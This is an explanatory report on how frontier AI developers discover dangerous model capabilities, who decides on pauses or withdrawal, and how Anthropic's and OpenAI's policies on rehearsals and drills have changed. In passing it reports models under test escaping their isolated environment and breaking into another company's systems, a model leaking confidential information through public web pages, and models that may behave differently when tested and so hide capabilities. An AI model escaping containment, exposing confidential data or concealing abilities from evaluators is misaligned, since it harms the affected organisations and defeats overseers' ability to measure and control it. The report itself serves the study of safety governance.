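# Rehearsing the discovery of a dangerous capability inside a frontier AI developer

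## What it means to discover a dangerous capability, and what a rehearsal is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model's abilities emerge from training and are not individually programmed, so staff learn what a new model can do by testing and using it. Sometimes they discover a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

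Most of the leading developers have written down what they will do if they discover a dangerous capability, including who examines the finding, who hears about it, and who may hold back a release or stop the training. A sensible procedure can still fail the first time anyone needs it, which is why offices with a fire plan also hold fire drills. The question here is whether such a procedure works when people must use it under time pressure, with doubtful evidence and at commercial cost, and how much of that a company can learn by practising.

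### What makes a capability dangerous

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor's credible path to a particular harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a person without centrifuges or fissile material, but it might be a good deal of help to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. Whether a model's capability is dangerous therefore depends partly on who might use it, which test scores don't measure.

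Developers try to settle some of this beforehand by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards or a pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models, covered twelve published policies and found thresholds in nine. The thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A typical threshold is reached when the model can "significantly help" someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Someone then has to decide whether the model's test scores show that its help would be significant.

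### How a model is made and tested

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model gradually learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them has a copy of the model.

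Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. In recent years a growing share of the improvement in models has come from this stage, so a model's abilities can jump late in development. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which they can test or go back to. They also keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, mainly for testing.

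Tests for dangerous abilities, called capability evaluations, vary widely in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they provide. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of its members' practice, starts with the least demanding method, which is to run the new model on standard benchmarks and compare it with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. That takes days. If the new model performs too well for the comparison to be reassuring, testers look at bottlenecks, the specific skills (laboratory technique, for instance) that experts believe stop most would-be attackers. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something unexpected. The most direct evidence comes from simulating a large part of an attack, for example by having novices work through harmless stand-in steps with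 and without the model's help. These studies require so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model. Release follows, whether to a few partners, paying customers or anyone who wants to download the weights. In practice the stages overlap, and testing often continues while employees already use the model.

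### Four moments of discovery

A dangerous capability can be discovered at any of these stages. In general, the earlier the discovery, the more the company can still undo, but the less evidence it has.

During training, the first sign is likely to be an unexpected jump on the cheap benchmarks that staff run on successive checkpoints. Almost everything is still reversible at this stage. The company can halt the run, keep the last checkpoint and resume later, though this delays the model and leaves chips idle or doing other work. OpenAI, for example, restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, 2026, after pausing it until new safety and security requirements were in place. Few people can use the model yet, but it could still cause harm. A thief who copied the weights would have them permanently, and a model able to act on its own might do something unforeseen even in a controlled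 setting. The harder problem is interpreting the results, because benchmarks may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that extrapolating from early snapshots to final abilities remains difficult.

Tests before release give firmer evidence because they examine a finished candidate. The company can still delay release, add filters, restrict the model to vetted partners or never release it. It probably has less flexibility than it had a month earlier, because it has customers and competitors to consider. The testers, any outside partners with early access and often the employees are exposed. Exposure can also extend further than anyone intended. In July 2026, CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

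Using a model internally puts the developer itself at risk. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI did so for about six months with GPT-4. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it in April 2026. During this period, the model and the employees working with it may be able to reach the training infrastructure, the company's code, its security controls and the weights. A malicious employee with access to a helpful-only version would also have a tool that outsiders cannot buy.

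Cutting off access at this point is simple in principle, but undoing what the model has already done is harder. Before opening Mythos Preview to general internal use, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, which found no reason to stop. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. In very rare cases the model shared confidential information with employees through web pages that outsiders could also open, and withdrawing the model would not undo the disclosure if an outsider had already read the page. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to begin internal use than about public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal governance of these decisions may be largely absent.

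How much a developer can reverse after release depends on how it released the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten filters, limit use or switch the model off, though this disrupts everyone who has built something on it. The developer cannot undo attacks that have already been carried out. Other companies may also have trained their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation that can spread abilities even when the weights stay secret. If the developer published the weights, it cannot recall them. The Frontier Model Forum treats a deployment that the developer can quickly modify as a way to gather evidence while keeping the option to intervene, but adds that this helps with risks that build up gradually and much less with sudden, severe harm.

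### Who may act, and how the news reaches them

A decision right is the authority of a named person or body to make a given choice. If a company's rules let its head of safety stop a training run, she can do so without asking anyone. Understanding the test far better than she does wouldn't give a colleague that authority. An escalation path is the route a finding takes to the person or body with the decision right. For example, an engineer who sees a strange score messages the head of the testing team, who repeats the test and then calls the head of safety.

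Developers often deliberately give the jobs of noticing a dangerous capability and deciding what to do about it to different people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep testing teams separate from the teams that build the model, and some also separate testers from whoever makes the final go/no-go decision, so that the experts can judge the evidence without project pressure. That seems right, but each separation adds a step to the escalation path, and that step can fail for ordinary reasons. The head of testing might be on a plane, or might mistake the score for a software fault and leave it until Monday. Sharing responsibility among many people instead risks leaving nobody accountable. A reader can check that the written procedure names a decision-maker, but it's harder to tell from the document whether she will answer the phone.

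### Why a test result seldom settles the matter

What a model can do in a test depends on how hard the testers try to draw it out, which researchers call elicitation. Better prompts, extra training, more computing time, or tools and the software that connects them to the model ("scaffolding") can all raise a score without a new model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR on certain many-step tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. A careless test of a new model could score below a careful test of its predecessor. OpenAI's policy, in the passage that METR reproduces, therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

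Safety training can make capabilities harder to measure. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, the model's refusals lowered its scores on several weapons-related tests, so the company used scores from an earlier helpful-only version for those tests. Even that version occasionally refused. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and a model that behaves differently when tested could hide a capability entirely.

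The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the opposite error, an "evaluation gap" in which strong test performance often overstates practical usefulness. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The first result alone would give a developer good reason for alarm, and the second would not entirely remove it, because models have improved since the trial.

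The tests also aren't keeping up with the models. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

One convincing demonstration shows that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot would require trying every way of asking, including ways nobody has thought of yet. So developers tend to say that they cannot rule a capability out. Several said this about biological weapons in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. OpenAI said the same about its forthcoming model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, having reached that conclusion the night before. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and treated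 the model as though it had.

This is probably the most important fact for anyone designing a rehearsal. An exercise that opens with "the model has crossed the threshold" skips what real decision-makers find hardest, which is deciding how much doubt justifies an expensive step.

### Kinds of rehearsal

Emergency planners have a settled vocabulary for exercises, and most of it applies to rehearsals at an AI developer. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), separates exercises in which people talk from exercises in which they act.

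The main discussion-based rehearsal is the tabletop exercise. Players sit together, hear about an invented emergency and discuss what they would do, in their own or assigned roles, without touching real systems. The scenario stays fixed in the basic version, but in a more advanced one the organisers add new information during play, called injects, such as a second test result that contradicts the first or a call from a journalist. A tabletop is good at exposing confusion about the plan, for instance when two executives discover that each believed the other could stop a training run. It cannot show whether the on-call engineer would wake up, or whether cutting off a model would also break the internal tools needed to investigate it. A game is similar, often with competing teams, but the players' choices have consequences they must then deal with.

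In this report, "live drill" means any rehearsal in which people carry out the response. A drill in the narrow sense checks one function in one organisation. At an AI developer, that might mean actually paging the staff on the escalation path, or revoking access to a model and timing how long it takes. FEMA notes that a drill needs clear procedures and people already trained in them, so a company still unsure who decides would do better to start with a tabletop. A functional exercise has managers respond in real time to a stream of simulated events, while the movement of people and equipment usually stays imaginary. A full-scale exercise involves several organisations and may mobilise actual staff and resources. The commitment required rises steeply along the range in FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, where seminars require the least and full-scale exercises the most.

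A developer can also rehearse the testing. After its 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that it should have tried the evaluations on an earlier snapshot to find their faults, and said it was investing in such dry runs. These give the testers useful practice, but not the person who must decide how to respond to the results.

Larger exercises need people besides the players. *Exercise Plan* (2020), a template from the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), provides for simulators, who play outsiders such as reporters or relatives according to a scripted list of events, and evaluators, who record how the players perform against targets set beforehand. An AI company could add a large customer threatening to leave, or news that a rival has just launched. These events would at least make the players argue about money, but no one would actually lose any,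 so an executive who readily halts an imaginary training run has given only weak evidence of what she would do in a real launch week.

Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which in FEMA's scheme sets out strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions and informs an improvement plan. In the earlier example, they might write that nobody could pause the run while the head of safety was unreachable, and that she must name a deputy by the end of the month.

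## Anthropic's written procedure and its promise to run exercises

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The voluntary policy describes how the company looks for catastrophic risks in its models and who decides what to do about them. In version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic promised to run exercises for emergencies. That promise is absent from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

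Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the main decisions. The RSO is an employee whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. The board of directors oversees them both. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of the board and also receives the main risk documents.

### From test result to decision under version 2.2

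The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) starts with a quick check of whether a model needs full testing. It does if its "effective compute" has grown fourfold since the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a fourfold gain is equivalent to training the earlier model with four times the computing power. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can also order full testing at their discretion. When a model meets neither fixed condition, a surprise such as a strange test score therefore leads to full testing only if somebody tells the RSO and the RSO takes it seriously.

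In full testing, staff first work out who might misuse the model and how. They then test helpful-only versions, with as much elicitation as a realistic attacker could manage, and estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The policy allows about a month for this, including the final decision.

Staff put the findings in a capability report, where they must argue that the model is far enough below every threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. This seems sensible when tests are uncertain, because a doubtful result leads to stronger safeguards without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous.

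The chief executive and the RSO read the report and decide whether the argument succeeds and whether to release the model. Under the policy, they will "likely" take comments from colleagues and outside experts before deciding a high-stakes case. If they choose to release, they send the decision, the report and the comments to the board and the LTBT before going ahead. Both bodies can then object, but the release does not need their consent.

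A model that has or may have crossed the threshold needs a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the weights. Anthropic must notify the US government and test whether the model needs even stronger safeguards. Staff then write a safeguards report arguing that the protections are good enough, which goes to the same two people for a decision.

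The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, no deputy for either, and no deadline in hours or days for an urgent finding. Anthropic may well have settled these points in internal documents.

### When the safeguards are not ready

If a discovery shows that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, the chief executive and the RSO may approve interim measures, which must give the same level of assurance but can be quicker or simpler. For a released model, Anthropic could block some answers, pass questions in one field to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it could move them to an isolated network. Among equally safe options, the company picks the one that disrupts customers least. The two executives share their plan with the board and the LTBT.

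If interim measures are not enough, the policy requires Anthropic to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold until it can meet the deployment standard. If the problem is security, Anthropic must delete the weights. The policy adds that such steps "should rarely be necessary", which is probably right given how many interim options there are. Anthropic can restore a withdrawn model the next day, but deletion destroys months of work and the model that investigators would want to examine. The policy does not specify who orders deletion or whether anyone must confirm it.

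If a model needs the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic has not met it, the company may not train another model that is equally or more capable. Staff track the effective compute of the model in pretraining, and if it reaches that of the earlier model, Anthropic must pause training until the security is in place. The filters against misuse don't have to be ready for training to continue. The policy also commits Anthropic to warning its staff that such pauses might happen.

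This rule would stop a run that was growing too capable for the company's security. It might not stop a run that produced an alarming result, because the trigger is a comparison with a model that Anthropic has already assessed. Such a result would have to go through the RSO, who approves training decisions in general.

### The Readiness clause

Under the heading "Readiness", version 2.2 commits Anthropic to writing internal procedures for three kinds of emergency:

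- pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold;
- responding to a security incident involving the weights;
- responding to severe jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) or other vulnerabilities in released models, including by restricting access if nothing else works.

The clause ends with the promise itself: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

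The commitment does not specify how often exercises will happen, whether they will be discussions or live drills, who will take part, or whether anyone outside the company will hear about them. A single tabletop exercise among security engineers, without the chief executive, would arguably satisfy it. The policy's opening summary mentions the procedures but not the exercises. An appendix lists "compliance drills" among the company's basic security practices but does not describe them.

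The chosen emergencies are good ones to practise, since delay and overreaction could both do harm in each of them. But the training scenario begins after somebody has concluded that the model reached the threshold, so it skips the argument over doubtful evidence. The clause also doesn't clearly cover harm done by a model during internal use, such as when Mythos Preview left confidential web pages open to outsiders.

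### What version 3.4 prescribes after a discovery

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the capability and safeguards reports with Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release should follow. The report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, which was not required in the 2025 capability reports.

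Version 3.4 has a rule for discoveries made between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than before, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30-day duty applies only to risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) and from the automation of AI research. If staff found that an internal model was unusually good at helping to design a biological weapon, the rule would not require Anthropic to publish anything until it released the model. Version 3.0, five months earlier, had applied the 30-day duty to all of the policy's risk categories.

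The steps that version 2.2 laid down for a company without adequate safeguards have gone. Version 3.4 has no required withdrawal, no deletion of weights and no automatic pause in pretraining. Anthropic does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs with known chemical or biological weapons. Its promises to delay development are narrower. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations:

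- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, in which case it will delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, in which case it will delay until it matches their standard.

In any other situation, the company writes, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

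It could also be hard to recognise that a model has crossed the research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. If models normally become nine times better in a year by the policy's measure (threefold from extra computing and threefold from better methods), doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make them 81 times better (9 × 9). No test of a single model can show this, so the discovery would probably rest on an argument about a trend line. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, so staff rehearsing for it would at least need to check that they were all using the same version.

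Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 sets a threshold for hacking ability, the capability that made Mythos Preview unusual. Version 2.2 listed it as something to keep studying.

### Who must approve and who only hears

The rewrite keeps the chief executive and the RSO in their central role. It mostly changes when the board and the LTBT find out, and in one case it now requires both to agree.

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
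|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence and deciding on release | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| When the board and LTBT receive the decision | Before a release goes ahead | Promptly after the two executives approve a Risk Report |
| Going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks | Board may lower the required safeguards, after consulting the LTBT | Board and LTBT must both approve the Risk Report |
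| Changing the policy | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board, after consulting the LTBT |

The third row concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own model adds little danger because other companies' models would pose the danger anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the two executives can no longer decide alone, which gives the LTBT a veto it did not have in 2025. Since April 2026 the LTBT can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers.

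The veto depends on someone judging the argument about rivals to be a major one, and the policy does not assign that judgement to anyone. The chief executive and the RSO would presumably make it first, and in a hurried week they would have an obvious reason to treat the argument as secondary.

The board and the LTBT are no longer guaranteed to be informed before each release. Anthropic must brief the LTBT "regularly" on training, test results and risk analyses, but the policy sets no interval and has no matching provision for the board. Board members can ask for information themselves. A drill could measure how long after a worrying result either body knows enough to ask the right question.

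### Anthropic's case for the rewrite

The main changes came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. In the introduction, Anthropic argues that risk depends on all developers together. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and stopped promising to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

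*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is cautiously sympathetic to the update. GovAI worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

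The older text was more useful to an employee who had just found something alarming. She could point to a sentence requiring withdrawal or a pause, and anyone who wanted to continue would have had to explain why it did not apply. Under version 3.4, she usually has to persuade two executives that stopping is worthwhile, perhaps in the week of a launch. GovAI's point still matters, because a rule that executives would abandon under pressure might give her false confidence. Version 2.2 itself had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures, though Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

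### What happened to the exercises

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to run exercises. The Readiness clause is not among the seven measures in that version's governance section. Version 3.4 lists eight measures, because Anthropic added the LTBT briefings in April, but none concerns incident procedures or exercises. The policy's summary of planned safeguards includes attempts to break the defences of Anthropic's own models and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, but no rehearsal of the company's response.

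Neither the introduction to version 3.0 nor its changelog mentions the dropped clause. The changelog calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and add measures for transparency and accountability. The argument about competitors does not explain the omission. Anthropic might lose its position if it paused while rivals kept going, but an exercise takes only a day or so of people's time, and its value doesn't depend on what any other company does.

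Anthropic may have moved the promise to another document. It also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California, and the RSP leaves regulatory requirements to separate documents. Anthropic's announcement of the framework says that it covers hacking risks, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. The announcement does not mention exercises, so it is unclear whether the framework includes the promise.

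It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the promise while it stood, which was for at least nine months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported no exercise of this kind up to late May 2026, and a limited search found no public account of one elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because companies have good reasons to keep security rehearsals private. A list of the faults they found would help an attacker. But Anthropic could have published the date, an outline of the scenario and the number of corrective actions without much danger. Outsiders currently have no way to tell whether a company has practised.

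### Reporting a breach

Staff who think Anthropic has broken its own policy can report it anonymously. Under version 2.2, these reports went to the RSO, or could go to the board if they were about the RSO. Since version 3.0, staff can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not an investigation confirms them, and must hear promptly about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

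AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed the reporting policy as Anthropic first published it. It pointed out that the policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP and is not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules that were not public at the time. The policy also appeared to be open to outside testers and research partners.

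These channels help most when someone has ignored a rule. A tester with an alarming score has no breach to report, so she depends on the ordinary escalation path. If she passes the result on and the executives decide to continue, under version 2.2 she might have complained that they skipped a required step. Version 3.4 requires fewer steps, so more such disputes will count as disagreements about judgement, which the reporting policy was not designed to settle. She could still raise the matter after reading the full Risk Report, which goes to at least 200 employees, but that may be months later.

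Both versions also commit Anthropic to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the decisions were good. While the Readiness clause was in force, a reviewer could have asked for evidence that exercises had taken place, but version 3.4 contains no promise of exercises to check. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's page of updates gave no results from any such review.

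### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024, after a year under the first RSP, Anthropic disclosed four failures to follow the policy. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The policy also required tests to show that a model was a full sixfold increase in effective compute short of danger, and the tests in one field were not designed to show this.

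Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and said it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It lengthened the testing interval to six months, arguing that the old deadline had led to rushed work. The three days probably did no harm, since the teams used them to improve their tests.

The missing techniques are more worrying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that omitting them had made it underestimate its models by much, and it began tracking such gaps systematically. But a test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning can miss an ability that any competent user would find, leaving no alarming score to escalate. These omissions happened during routine work, with no emergency or launch that week, and a dry run of the evaluations could have caught them.

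## OpenAI's written procedure and how other developers compare

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI promised rehearsals more specifically than Anthropic did in version 2.2 of its policy, naming a body to call them and suggesting how often to hold them. OpenAI dropped the promise in the April 2025 version, which it was still applying in September 2026.

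### The safety drills of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of staff from across the company who review evidence of severe risks and advise the leadership. The SAG was to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The Preparedness team, which also ran the capability tests, was to manage the drills.

OpenAI wanted staff to work out default responses to foreseeable emergencies and practise them until they had "muscle memory". It also wanted to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The second aim is more ambitious, since a company may know how to stop a training run and still be reluctant to do it. But the drills followed the framework's usual decision process, in which the SAG's chair recommends and the leadership decides. The chief executive could therefore have rejected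 a drill meant to test their own behaviour under commercial pressure, although the board could have overruled that decision.

Under the beta, the Preparedness team normally reported once a month to the SAG, the leadership and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the SAG to handle its report urgently, and the SAG's chair would arrange any immediate response with the leadership.

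OpenAI illustrated the fast track with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, and new forecasts suggest that the next model will reach the highest risk level for hacking within six months. The SAG accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. Development of that model stops until safeguards are sufficient, and the board does not overrule the decision. This case would make a fairly easy drill, because the players have six months to prepare and nobody disputes the forecast. OpenAI's other example, about a model that is too persuasive, goes just as smoothly.

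In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that risky decisions should need the consent of four groups, and that each group should have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency until there had been time to think. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it. More buttons would mean more false alarms, but a halt of a few hours usually does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

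### Why OpenAI dropped the drills

The change log of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve key changes, and the tenth begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. Anthropic gave no explanation when it dropped its own promise.

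The reason is partly convincing, because OpenAI was releasing models more often than before and a yearly drill might have rehearsed a response to safeguards that no longer existed. But a red team that can find a trick to defeat a filter will not usually discover that two executives each expect the other to switch the model off. Red-teaming also doesn't put commercial pressure on the people who decide, and applying that pressure was half the purpose of the 2023 drills.

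OpenAI could "deprioritize" drills and still hold them, but the rest of the 2025 framework does not mention them. Neither version describes a drill that took place, and the change log gives neither the number of drills held nor any lessons from them. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was ending an existing practice or abandoning a plan it had never carried out.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which was to manage the drills. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

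### Who decides at OpenAI

Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside testers. If it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it reads a second report on the planned safeguards, judges whether they are sufficient and sends a recommendation to the leadership.

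"Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. It can decide without consulting them, and the framework states that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The leadership does not have to wait for the board, so a reversal might come only after the release. Under the 2023 version, the board was to receive a monthly report and the relevant documents without having to ask. Under the 2025 version, it is promised "visibility into processes" and can request more, but the right to request more helps only directors who know there is something to ask about.

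OpenAI's arrangement should be quicker than Anthropic's in an emergency, because it needs one person's consent rather than two and the chief executive can name a substitute. However, it also depends heavily on one person's judgement. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI does not need the board's approval in advance, whereas under Anthropic's version 3.4 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on such an argument.

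The 2025 version keeps the fast track but words it more vaguely. In 2023 the Preparedness team could request it, but the wording is now that "we" can, so an engineer with an urgent finding would need to know whom to ask. Neither version sets a deadline in hours for the SAG to respond.

### What High and Critical require

The 2025 framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful new risk of it, without ready precedent. OpenAI applies both thresholds in three fields.

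| Field | A model is High if it can | High requires | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
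| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
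| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security | Fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The High requirements mostly apply at release, although security controls must be in place during development. A model rated High in biology could therefore go into wide internal use without the safeguards against misuse that a public release would require.

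If a model is Critical in any of the three fields, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the Critical standard was still unwritten in April 2025. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, still described the revision as future work, eleven days after OpenAI had determined that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

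The order to halt is also unclear in two ways. The 2023 version allowed work that makes a model safer to continue during a halt, but the 2025 instruction has no such exception. Taken literally, it might forbid the extra training that would make the model refuse dangerous requests. The instruction also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that actually keep the risk low during development, but an executive in a hurry could easily rely on the first passage alone. A two-hour tabletop exercise would probably reveal both problems.

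### The incident response plan

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for emergencies that start with something a model or a user has done. The plan is not public, but a two-page summary appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to explain how it meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

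A report of a possible incident can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, judge how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the root cause, scope and effects, and contain the problem if necessary. Afterwards OpenAI makes longer-term repairs and "may" hold a retrospective. It also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident and, if so, sends the authorities the relevant information within the legal deadline.

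This is a sensible sequence, but the summary does not identify who judges severity or who may order a model offline. It gives no time limits apart from the legal deadlines. It does not mention any test of the plan, although the same document describes red-teaming, penetration tests and audits of the company's security controls. The optional retrospective is the closest equivalent to an after-action report, but it follows real incidents. The full plan may contain all the missing details.

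It is also unclear whether an alarming test result counts as an incident. If it does, it goes to the response teams; otherwise, it goes to the SAG. The two documents also use different thresholds for harm. The risks in the governance framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it appears in the governance framework as "harmful manipulation". A tester who finds that a model is alarmingly good at manipulating people would have to work out which document covers her finding before she knew whom to call.

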